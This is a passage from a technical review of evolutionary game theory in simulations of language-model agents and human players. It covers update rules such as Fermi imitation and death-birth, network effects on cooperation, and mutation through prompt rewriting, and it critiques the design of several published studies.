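Without selection, the expected Collective share is 50%, because random changes of attitude are equally likely in both directions. Selection at β = 1 favoured the Selfish attitude in five of the six conditions, and the Collective share was above 50% only in the common-pool game in small groups. In the public goods game with groups of four, the share was 40%, which Willis and colleagues describe as remaining high although it is below 50%.

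At β = 0.25, the Collective shares in groups of 64 were higher than at β = 1 in all three games, but still far below 50%. They were higher because weaker selection left the population closer to an even split. A move towards 50% cannot explain the 61% share in the small-group common-pool game, so the Collective attitude must have earned higher payoffs there for at least part of the time.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that such rules, under which agents consider only what others earn, put an upper limit on cooperation when defectors earn more than cooperators in the same situation. Agents that instead consider what they would earn by switching can exceed this limit. The paper demonstrates this with a public goods game in which players contribute different amounts.

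In the collective-risk game, welfare is lowest when a group falls one contributor short, because the contributions are then wasted. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%, so the 23% to 26% in the table represents almost complete failure. In the other two games, a group of defectors scores zero.

In large groups, the rule mostly favoured GPT-5.4 Mini with the Selfish attitude, which at β = 1 reached 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Groups made up mostly of these strategies produce nearly the lowest possible welfare in the public goods game. Users copied the strategies because they earned more than others in mixed populations, and the harm to welfare appeared only once they were common.

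### How small groups can favour cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A group of four is much more likely than a group of 64 to consist entirely of Collective users. If such groups do well enough, other users will copy their members, even though Collective users often do worse than Selfish ones in mixed groups.

Letting agents copy better-paid peers can sustain cooperation, but only if cooperation is conditional. In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets half a unit back. If Collective users always contributed, regardless of what the others did, they would earn half a unit less per round on average than Selfish users, whatever the mix of the two, even counting the successful all-Collective groups.

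Now suppose that Collective users contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. Gemini's typical Collective strategy in this game is close to this rule. Selfish users never contribute. In a group of four Collective users, each earns 2 units per round, or 40 over the game. In a mixed group, the Collective users contribute once, see that someone did not, and stop. They finish 1 unit behind their Selfish groupmates, and everyone earns about 20.

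If half of a large population is Collective, a Collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three members are also Collective. Collective users then average 22.6 units and Selfish users 20.8. In groups of 64, the chance that the other 63 are all Collective is practically zero, so Collective users average 20.0 and Selfish users 21.0. Collective users earn more than Selfish users once they make up about 30% of the population in groups of four, or about 95% in groups of 64.

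Rescaling the payoffs does not explain why cooperation did worse in larger groups. In the public goods game, a defector earns one unit more than a cooperator in the same round, which is 0.50 of the possible payoff range in groups of four but only 0.34 in groups of 64. Within a group, the same β therefore selects less strongly against cooperators when the group is larger.

Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 and found almost no change. In groups of four, the Collective share stayed at 40% in the public goods game, rose from 18% to 19% in the collective-risk game and fell from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game. Welfare changed by no more than two points in any condition. These results are some evidence against luck as the main reason small groups help. With only a few games, some Collective users will happen to meet mostly other Collective users, and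 their high scores may lead others to imitate them, but this luck averages out over more games.

So the average payoff, including the occasional very successful group, seems to matter, as in the example above, and lucky groups probably did not sustain cooperation. The Fermi formula supports this because at β = 1 it is almost a straight line over gaps from 0 to 1. A gap that is 0 half the time and 0.5 otherwise leads to copying 56.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a steady gap of 0.25. At β = 4 the figures are 69% and 73%, so luck could matter more there, but Willis and colleagues varied the number of games only at β = 1.

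### When attitudes and outcomes disagree

In the small-group common-pool game, the Collective share fell from 61% to 56% and then to 12% as selection became stronger, while welfare rose from 83% to 91% and then to 94%. Cooperation therefore seems to collapse when measured by the number of Collective users, but to improve when measured by the shared stock.

Willis and colleagues explain this through the choice of model. Gemini's strategies maintain the stock well in groups of four, even when all of them are Selfish, and stronger selection favoured Gemini:

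| Percentage of users | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Collective | 29 | 43 | 11 |
| Gemini, Selfish | 27 | 41 | 87 |
| Claude and GPT together | 44 | 16 | 2 |

At β = 1, most users had moved to Gemini, but its two attitudes were still about equally common, which suggests that they earned similar amounts. At β = 4, a small advantage for the Selfish attitude was probably enough for it to take over. Gemini preserves the stock with either attitude, so the change did little harm.

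The labels were also least reliable in this game. For all three models, the strategies written under the word "collective", a quarter of the Collective set, were closer to the Selfish strategies than to those written under the other three Collective synonyms.

Measuring how often strategies cooperate does not solve the problem either. Willis and colleagues tested each strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a seven-round game with four players. By this measure, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated only 12% of the time in the common-pool game, less than any other set. But most of those sequences would rarely occur in real play. Gemini's Selfish strategies are more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, and a group that starts by cooperating may never reach the situations where these strategies would defect.

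Reporting welfare alone would have the opposite weakness. The population at β = 4 depends on one model's Selfish strategies behaving well in groups of four. In groups of 64, even Gemini's Collective strategies reach only about half of the possible welfare when they play only each other. Reporting attitudes, actions and outcomes separately can show a designer this kind of dependence.

### Punishment at dinner

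In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had a language model make the decisions during play, unlike the 512-user simulation, where the strategies are fixed code. Eight agents, all running Llama 3 70B, met in a virtual pub and café in two groups of four. They had agreed to split the bill, and each chose a budget or a premium meal. Ordering the premium meal counted as defection, because the others would pay for part of it.

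Each agent's prompt gave it one of four strategies, taken from a 1992 model of punishment by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

- *Cooperator-punishers* order the budget meal and punish those who don't.
- *Easy-going cooperators* order the budget meal and never punish.
- *Reluctant cooperators* order the premium meal until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.
- *Moralists* order the budget meal and punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

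After each dinner, agents compared their utility with that of a random agent from either group and copied its strategy with the Fermi probability, at β = 1. The starting mix had either two or three reluctant cooperators. Each mix had one run of ten dinners under each of three punishment rules. Under one rule, the prompt did not specify the losses from punishment. Under the other two, punishment took 1 unit from the punisher and either 3 or 6 from the punished agent.

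When the prompt gave no costs, reluctant cooperators took over the population with both starting mixes, in one case by the second dinner. When the prompt gave costs, reluctant cooperators disappeared in all four runs, and moralists either took over or shared the population with cooperator-punishers. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that explicit punishment drives the spread of cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts, but they call the study preliminary and say it needs systematic testing.

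A single run with eight agents is very weak evidence, because chance alone changes such a small population quickly. If all agents update together and payoffs make no difference, then after ten dinners two randomly chosen agents have about a two in three chance of having inherited their strategies from the same original agent. The six runs together are better evidence, because reluctant cooperators would win both runs without stated costs and lose all four runs with stated costs by chance no more than about 2% of the time.

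The language model's contribution is less clear. The model followed its assigned strategy in every ordering decision and nearly every punishment decision, so when the prompt stated the costs, the simulation was close to a conventional one with programmed agents. The model's own judgement mattered most when the prompt left the costs open. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that it then chose punishments too small to make defection unprofitable.

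Changing the punishment also changed the strength of selection. If two agents' payoffs are otherwise equal, a punishment that takes 3 units from the punished agent and 1 from the punisher leaves the punished agent 2 units behind. If it takes 6 units instead of 3, the gap is 5. At β = 1, the punished agent copies the punisher 88% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99% of the time when it is 5. To find out whether harsher punishment works by changing incentives or by speeding up imitation, a designer could lower β as the punishment rises.

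Warnakulasuriya and colleagues describe the agents' utilities as based on accumulated rewards and penalties. If these totals carry over from one dinner to the next, the gaps between agents tend to grow, so selection becomes stronger during the run. An agent that has just changed its strategy also keeps the score it earned with the old one, and others may copy the new strategy because of that score. Resetting the scores after each update would prevent both effects.

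Their graphs show the agents' strategies but not which meals they order. A reluctant cooperator that has been punished orders the budget meal from then on, so a population of only reluctant cooperators could be fully cooperative or not cooperative at all. The share of premium meals at each dinner would have shown how cooperative the population was.

### Imitation through the prompt

A language model can also do the imitating itself. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes two versions of a fishing game. In one, programmed agents use the Fermi formula to copy one another's fishing effort, monitoring and beliefs about fair harvests. In the other, the program shows each language-model agent a summary of what a few random peers did and how they fared, and leaves the model to decide how to use it.

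The second version has no β, so experimenters cannot set how strongly a payoff gap affects the agents. The effect may differ between models and between wordings of the prompt. The same agents also remain throughout, so any change in behaviour is learning within a run.

Agents in this game are not told the payoff formula. In each round they choose how hard to fish, use up a fixed amount of food, and may pay to punish someone. They then propose rules for the group and vote on them, and the winning rule appears in everyone's next prompt. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapses or any agent starves. Survival time therefore does not measure restraint alone. When fish were plentiful, groups of smaller models with altruistic starting beliefs sometimes caught too little and starved.

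Gupta and colleagues removed voting, social learning or both for three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B). They report the average survival time for each reduced version and an overall average of 21.0 rounds. Judging by the sample sizes in their tests, this overall average covers all four versions, which would put the full version at about 23 rounds.

| Version | Average rounds survived |
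|---|---|
| Voting and social learning | About 23 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

They conclude that cooperation needs coordination, whether through imitation or an explicit rule. The averages support this much better for voting than for imitation. Voting alone added 11 rounds to survival, while social learning alone added little more than one. Adding social learning to voting seems to have shortened survival by about four rounds, although they do not report a direct test of this. The averages also combine models with very different results. With voting only, GPT-4o survived for 16.7 rounds and the other two models for 32.3.

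Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, particularly when the group starts with selfish beliefs. In a fishery, the agent that takes the most does best at first, but its overfishing later leaves a smaller stock for everyone. An agent that compares recent catches sees the benefit of overfishing before the damage. The Fermi rule would have the same weakness if the program applied it after every round. But in the 512-user simulation, users compare scores only after whole games of 20 rounds, and by then users who exhausted the stock have already lowered their own payoffs.

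## Restricting copying to neighbours on a network

In most of the experiments so far, an agent could copy or replace any other agent in the population. A designer can instead place the agents on a network, where each one plays with and copies only its neighbours. Copies then stay close to the agents they came from, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. These clustered cooperators earn most of their payoff from each other, while defectors surrounded by defectors have nobody to exploit.

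Whether restricting copying to neighbours is enough to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs and the shape of the network. It also depends on easily overlooked details of the update rule, such as whether all agents update at once and whether removal comes before copying.

### Copying the best neighbour

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the best-known version of neighbour-only copying in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992). Their players sit on a square grid and either always cooperate or always defect. Each one plays its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns *b* from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, with all players updating at once and no randomness in the rule.

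Suppose *b* = 1.9. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours plus itself and earns 6. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.7, so it switches to cooperation. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.5. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns only 9, so defection spreads from the corners.

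Cooperators gain ground along straight borders and lose it at corners, and neither type dies out. When *b* is between 1.8 and 2, the share of cooperators settles at about 32% from almost any starting arrangement. In a well-mixed population with *b* = 1.9, defectors would always earn 1.9 times as much as cooperators and take over.

### The dispute over simultaneous updating

Huberman and Glance (1993) objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that this result depended on everyone updating at once. They started with a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. They then let at most one player update at a time and recalculated scores after every change. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting.

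This is likely because one-at-a-time updating leaves ragged borders, with many exposed corners where defectors do best. Huberman and Glance argued that people in social systems rarely all act at the same moment, so a simulation of such a system should not update everyone at once.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* that the essential results still hold in continuous time. They also hold when players are scattered at random in two or three dimensions, and when the highest scorer is more likely, but not certain, to win a site.

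Both sides can be right, because the order of updating decides whether cooperation survives at *b* = 1.9 but not at *b* = 1.2. On the same grid with *b* = 1.2, the single defector earns 9.6, and if everyone updates together, all eight neighbours copy it. The best-placed of these nine defectors now earn only 6, next to cooperators earning 8, so all but the central one switch back, and the cycle repeats. If players update one at a time, the first neighbour to update copies the defector, and the two defectors then earn 8.4 each. Every cooperator next to them can also see a cooperator earning 9, so defection stops spreading, with two defectors among 9,801 players.

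Huberman and Glance also tried updating agents one at a time using out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. This matters for simulations of people choosing AI assistants, since users may well judge an assistant by results that are weeks old.

Neither simultaneous nor one-at-a-time updating is correct in general. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* treats simultaneous updating as a model of non-overlapping generations and one-at-a-time updating as a model of overlapping ones. A provider that replaces every customer's model on the same day is closer to simultaneous updating, while customers who switch when they choose are closer to one-at-a-time updating. Simultaneous updating can also trap a population in an oscillation that has nothing to do with the agents' strategies. The simulations in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* update one random agent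 at a time to prevent this.

### Whether removal or copying comes first

Under Nowak and May's rule, the neighbour with the highest payoff is always copied. When payoffs instead only change the probability of being copied, whether a network helps cooperators at all can depend on whether removal or copying happens first.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the donor game on networks where each player has *k* neighbours. A cooperator gives to all of them, at cost *c* and benefit *b* each, and a defector gives to none. They compared three update rules:

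- *Death-birth*: the program removes a random agent, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to fitness.
- *Imitation*: a random agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again in proportion to fitness, with its own fitness counted among the options.
- *Birth-death*: the program picks an agent to copy in proportion to fitness, and the copy replaces a random neighbour.

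A ring, where *k* = 2, shows why the order matters. Let *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and suppose a row of cooperators meets a row of defectors:

| | Inner cooperator | Border cooperator | Border defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Under birth-death, the border moves only when one of the two border agents replaces the other. The defector earns 5 and the cooperator 3, so the border tends to move in the defectors' favour. Under death-birth, the payoffs of the agents one step back from the border also matter, and a cooperator has the better chance of filling the empty place whichever border agent is removed. If the border cooperator is removed, the inner cooperator, which earns 8, competes with the border defector, which earns 5. If the border defector is removed, the border cooperator, which earns 3, competes with the inner defector, which earns 0.

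The table below gives the general conditions, which assume weak selection and a population much larger than *k*. The last column applies them to a network with four neighbours per agent and a benefit five times the cost.

| Update rule | Selection favours cooperation if | *k* = 4 and *b*/*c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | *b*/*c* > *k* | Favoured, since 5 > 4 |
| Imitation | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 | Opposed, since 5 < 6 |
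| Birth-death | Never | Opposed |

"Favours" means that a single cooperator placed at random in a population of *N* agents has a better chance of taking over than 1/*N*, the chance it would have under neutral selection.

The death-birth condition arises because a cooperator competing with a defector for an empty place has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector does, not counting the empty place. With the numbers above, that neighbour adds 5 to the cooperator's payoff and helping its own neighbours lowers it by 4, so the cooperator ends up 1 ahead. Under birth-death, the competitors are next to each other, so the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour. This cancels the cooperator's advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour and leaves it 4 behind. Imitation has a higher threshold than death-birth because an agent can keep its own strategy, which has the same effect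 as making it a neighbour of itself.

*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extends the birth-death result from one starting cooperator to any number in any arrangement. When every agent has the same number of neighbours, weak selection never favours cooperation under birth-death.

The names of the rules are slightly misleading, because the order is not quite what matters. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) compares four rules, which differ in whether payoff affects the first step or the second:

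| First step | Second step | Can the network help cooperators? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent at random | Neighbours compete by payoff to fill the place | Yes |
| Copy an agent at random | The copy tends to displace a low-scoring neighbour | Yes |
| Copy an agent chosen by payoff | The copy displaces a random neighbour | No |
| Remove an agent chosen for its low payoff | A random neighbour fills the place | No |

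In the first step, an agent is chosen from the whole population, and in the second, one of its neighbours is chosen. A network can help cooperators when agents compete by payoff within a neighbourhood, but under weak selection it makes no difference when they compete across the whole population.

The Moran process in Willis and colleagues' (2025) experiments first chooses which agent to copy based on payoff, so using it unchanged on a network would give the birth-death rule. The Fermi rule also behaves like birth-death here, because it compares only the two agents on either side of a border. If a designer adds a network to either rule and finds no extra cooperation, the reason may be the rule rather than the agents.

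Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call this sensitivity troubling, since births and deaths in nature don't strictly alternate. They proposed a process that uses death-birth for some steps and birth-death for the rest, and found that only pure birth-death gave a qualitatively different outcome. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, interpret death-birth as social learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and picks among its neighbours' strategies according to how well they do. This interpretation is more natural for a simulation of AI products.

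### When the rule applies to agent experiments

The condition *b*/*c* > *k* is for large populations. With *N* agents who each have *k* neighbours, the exact death-birth threshold under weak selection is

b/c > k(N − 2) / (N − 2k)

With four neighbours, the benefit-cost ratio must exceed 4.6 for 50 agents and 10 for 12 agents. A ratio of 5 is enough only with more than 32 agents, so the 12-agent populations in earlier sections would be too small.

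The prisoner's dilemma that most agent experiments use, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, has no single *b* and *c*. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. For a general payoff table, cooperators under death-birth are more likely to take over from defectors than the reverse if

(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. With four neighbours and the usual payoffs, the left side is 15 and the right side 20, so selection favours defectors. Cooperators have the advantage only on a ring with two neighbours, by 9 to 8.

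The effects are also very small when selection is weak. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated each setting a million times to measure them. Studies with language models usually have tens or hundreds of runs, far too few to detect a difference of that size. Selection in those runs is often strong, however, and these conditions are then only a rough guide.

These results apply to agents that always cooperate or always defect. Language-model agents usually play repeated games and respond to what others did, which can support cooperation even without a network.

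### Prompts in three languages

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts evolving language-model agents on several kinds of network. Fifty GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations. Each agent's strategy is a prompt in English, French or Hindi, which spreads by replication and changes by mutation.

Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, where most agents have a few links and a small number of hubs have many. It swung between extremes on the complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, and on the star, where 49 agents are linked only to one central agent. French populations were the most volatile, Hindi populations drifted towards defection, and English populations kept a balanced mix of strategies.

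The swings on the complete network, which amounts to a well-mixed population, may have little to do with language models. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) shows that mutation alone can produce cycles of cooperation and defection in such a population, even when the only strategies are always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. As in the donor game, unconditional cooperators spread and allow defectors to return, and then tit-for-tat recovers. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) argue more generally that populations will always move between levels of cooperation if new strategies can keep appearing. They expect mutation to matter more than how clever the strategies are.

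The star has a different weakness, which is the influence of its central agent. If fitness is total payoff, this agent has a large advantage because it plays 49 games while every other agent plays one. With the usual payoffs, it earns 147 per round when everyone cooperates, and the others earn 3 each. If copying also follows the links, the outer agents can copy only the central agent. A single mutation at the centre could then turn the whole population from cooperation to defection, and a later one could turn it back. Dividing each agent's payoff by its number of games would remove the central agent's advantage in score, but the outer agents would still have no one else to copy.

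Scale-free networks have the same feature in a milder form, since hubs play more games and have more neighbours to copy them. High cooperation on these networks could mean that cooperative hubs do well and spread their prompts. But only a handful of the 50 agents are hubs, so the result could depend heavily on their starting prompts. Many runs with different starting prompts for the hubs would show how much.

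Cooperation and fitness were positively correlated in most of the networks, but not in the complete network or the star. The correlation is good evidence of selection for cooperation only if it compares agents within the same generation. Across generations, average payoff rises with average cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, whichever strategies are spreading. Even within a generation, a higher average payoff does not guarantee that a strategy will spread when agents copy only their neighbours. *More Spatial Games* (Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May, 1994) shows that a strategy with the higher average payoff can decline steadily to extinction, because its high scorers may have no neighbours left to convert.

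The differences between languages have at least three possible causes. GPT-4o may play differently in Hindi, it may make Hindi prompts less cooperative when it mutates them, or selection may act differently on the resulting prompts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) provides independent evidence for the first. It compares English and Vietnamese prompts in a ten-round public goods game with no evolution. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages, but usually fell faster and further in Vietnamese. A neutral control in each language would show whether the Hindi drift occurs without selection.

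### Agents that decide for themselves

Other experiments place language-model agents on a fixed network without an update rule. Each agent sees what its neighbours did and chooses its next move, and no agent is replaced or copied. The network can still raise cooperation, because an agent that meets the same neighbours every round can reward or punish them.

David Rand and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in a ring network kept cooperating when the benefit-cost ratio exceeded their number of neighbours, but not otherwise. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling each model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory. They used rings of 8 or 25 agents with two, four or six neighbours each and benefit-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6, and ran each condition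 five times.

GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition with 25 agents, and in the smaller rings it fell into a two-round cycle that people did not show. GPT-4 cooperated more when partners changed at random than when it kept the same neighbours, whereas people did the opposite. But GPT-4 did respond to the benefit-cost ratio, tending to cooperate when it was at least as high as the number of neighbours. The conclusion by Han, Battu and colleagues that the models were largely insensitive to their surroundings therefore fits GPT-3.5 much better than GPT-4.

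Both models are now mainly of historical interest, but the reversed pattern has reappeared. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how smaller open models and people cooperate with either fixed or shuffled partners. People cooperated considerably more with fixed partners, while most of the models cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners were shuffled.

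In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) tested different network shapes with 50 agents running a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In two-player games, agents with "feeling" types cooperated in 76% of moves and those with "thinking" types in 22%. Cooperation was highest on a regular network where everyone had four neighbours, and fell as Qiu replaced more of the local links with random ones. Cooperation on the scale-free network was generally in between, whereas in the multilingual study the scale-free network had the most cooperation.

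The two rankings are compatible because hubs can do different things in the two designs. In the multilingual study, a hub with a high score can spread its prompt. Qiu's agents keep their personalities throughout, so a hub can only influence how its neighbours respond. Qiu's agents also choose a separate move for each neighbour, which lets them punish one defector without harming anyone else. Hubs still mattered in this design, since changing the personalities of the hubs alone, fewer than a tenth of the agents, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

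### A comparison with 1,229 people

The largest human dataset comes from Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, who had 625 people play on a lattice and 604 on an uneven network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. By the general condition above, death-birth selection would favour cooperators on the lattice, by 35 to 30. Instead, cooperation fell early on and then levelled off, at similar rates on both networks.

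*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the same experiment. The models differed widely, and Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the lattice. The table compares Llama 4 agents with people, and the spread is the standard deviation across individuals, in percentage points.

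| | People: cooperation | People: spread | Llama 4: cooperation | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Llama 4 reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the similar levels of cooperation on the two fixed networks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose this model out of nine because it matched the lattice data, so the averages are weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than they appear. On the uneven network, reshuffling lowered cooperation among people by 8 points and raised it among the Llama agents by 5.

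The agents were also too similar. If every agent had a 29% probability of cooperating in each of 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 percentage points in cooperation rates, nearly the whole spread among the Llama agents on the fixed lattice. A second model, Qwen3 32B, produced the same narrow range. Drawing each agent's temperature setting at random made little difference.

People and Llama agents also followed different decision rules. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, and their response depended on whether they themselves had cooperated or defected. Llama agents on the lattice were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had, if they had just defected themselves. If they had just cooperated, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing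 a fifth of the agents with random players reduced that difference to about 26 points.

In an evolutionary simulation, agents this similar would give the update rule very little to select from, even if their average were right.

### Whether people copy better-paid neighbours

Most update rules in this section assume that successful strategies spread because others copy them. If the agents represent human users, or assistants that users choose, this is an assumption about how people behave, and experimenters have tested it.

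*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), by Arne Traulsen and colleagues, measured how people placed on a virtual lattice changed strategy. The Fermi formula could describe part of their behaviour, but they also changed strategy spontaneously, more often than most models assume. In a simulation, that would correspond to a high mutation rate.

In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 players on small square lattices. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours, while those in the other ten had new ones after each interaction. Players updated their choices the same way in both treatments. When the researchers simulated populations that followed these measured rules, the lattice did not promote cooperation as it does in the standard models.

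Copying is hard to distinguish from other reasons for switching. Someone with three defecting neighbours who starts to defect may be copying high-earning defectors or may be tired of being exploited. Comparing cases where neighbours made the same choices but earned different amounts helps separate these explanations. If people copy success, they should switch to defection more often when the defectors earned more.

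A 2014 comparison of three lattice experiments, by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, found no significant support for copying the best neighbour or for pairwise comparison. The data fitted a rule in which people respond to how many neighbours cooperated and to their own last move, regardless of payoffs. This also explains why the shape of the network made so little difference to the 1,229 players, since a network helps cooperators in these models when their higher payoffs lead neighbours to copy them. Rand's ring experiment is still evidence that a fixed network can sustain human cooperation, but reciprocity between neighbours could explain that result without any copying of success.

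These experiments are a reason to doubt payoff-based copying as a model of how people choose whether to cooperate. They are weaker evidence about how people choose between AI assistants, as in the 512-user simulation by Willis and colleagues (2026). A user may have no strong feelings about a rival's assistant and just want the one that gets the best results. Published ratings would also make success easier to compare than in a laboratory game. Until someone measures how users switch assistants, a designer can run the simulation twice, once with agents that copy by payoff and once with agents that switch according to how their partners treated them, and check whether cooperation persists in both.

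## Deciding what new agents inherit and how it varies

An update rule determines which agents leave and which ones pass a trait to the newcomers. The designer must also decide what the newcomers inherit and how closely it matches the original. In language-model experiments, what newcomers inherit ranges from an exact copy of a label to a new strategy that the model writes after reading six others. Inexact inheritance can push a population towards or away from cooperation, even when payoffs do not affect which agents stay or become parents.

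### Exact copies with random switches

The simplest method copies a label and occasionally switches it at random. In the 512-user simulation, Willis and colleagues replace each part of a user's trait (the model or the attitude) with a random alternative 0.25% of the time. These switches may still push the population in a particular direction, even though the program ignores payoffs when it makes them.

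Random mutation can push the population in a particular direction. If 10% of users are Collective, nine times as many users can switch to Collective as can switch away from it. Mutation alone then raises the Collective share by 0.2 percentage points per generation, and it always pulls the population towards an even split. With more than two options, the pull depends on which options the designer lists. The donor game that Pires and colleagues study has three strategies: always give, never give, and give only to recipients with a good reputation. Two of the three give to recipients with a good reputation, so a random draw from the list favours giving to them.

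Game theorists usually assume that a mutation can turn any strategy into any other with equal probability. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other reasonable assumptions in two classic models, one of reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and one of punishment in a public goods game, and cooperation fell in both. But *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that, in games where cooperators give up a lot of payoff, there is more cooperation when most new strategies have cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1 than when these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The choice of assumption still matters when mutations are rare, because selection can only act on strategies that mutation produces.

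### Rewriting one parent's text

Changing random letters in an inherited sentence or prompt would mostly produce nonsense, so designers have a model reword it instead. Each new agent still has exactly one parent, which lets the program trace its descent, but the model's tendencies now affect how the text changes.

An early example is *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024), which gave each of 30 agents a personality description of about ten words. A small, now outdated Llama 2 model read the description and chose whether to cooperate after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. These 16 choices became the agent's fixed strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents reproduced in proportion to their average payoff, and each offspring had a 5% chance of getting a reworded description. To reword a description,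 the program picked "cooperative" or "selfish" at random and instructed the model to shift the tone that way.

Cooperation averaged 31% over 15 runs of 1,000 generations each. Populations spent long periods close to mutual defection, with occasional bursts of cooperation. In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, cooperation rose from about 5% to 55% in roughly 50 generations, and later fell from 75% to 15% just as quickly.

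Suzuki and Arita compared this with a control in which the program mutated the 16 choices directly, flipping one or two at random. Cooperation averaged 50% in the control, which they take as a sign that the personality descriptions made populations more prone to get stuck in defection. They may be right, but random flipping would also produce 50% without any selection, because it turns cooperation into defection as readily as the reverse.

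The equivalent baseline for the descriptions is unknown. Requests for cooperative and selfish rewordings were equally common, but they may not have changed behaviour by equal amounts. The model cooperated in about 10% of cases with the most selfish of the seven starting descriptions and about 70% with the most cooperative, so the midpoint is 40%. Some of the difference between 31% and 50% could therefore come from how the model interprets and rewrites descriptions, and runs with random copying would have shown how much.

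### Where repeated rewriting leads

Rewriting can move a population steadily in one direction without any selection. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes Griffiths and Kalish's proof of this for a chain of Bayesian learners, who combine what they observe with their prior beliefs. If each learner observes only the previous learner's output, the chain ends up reflecting those prior beliefs, whatever the first learner saw.

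Text that language models repeatedly rewrite changes in a similar way to information passed between ideal Bayesian learners, although the models are not ideal Bayesian learners themselves. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), each model in a chain receives the previous model's text and passes on its own version. The experiment tracks the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length to find attractors, the values towards which different starting texts converge.

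A designer could look for an attractor in generosity. Suppose a model rewrites strategies that give 20% into ones that give 32% on average, and strategies that give 80% into ones that give 68%. A straight line through these two points is

offspring's giving = 20 + 0.6 × parent's giving

The attractor is the point at which offspring give as much as their parents, which is 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50%. If the program replaces everyone each generation, a population that starts at 20% moves to 32%, then 39%, then 44%, even without selection.

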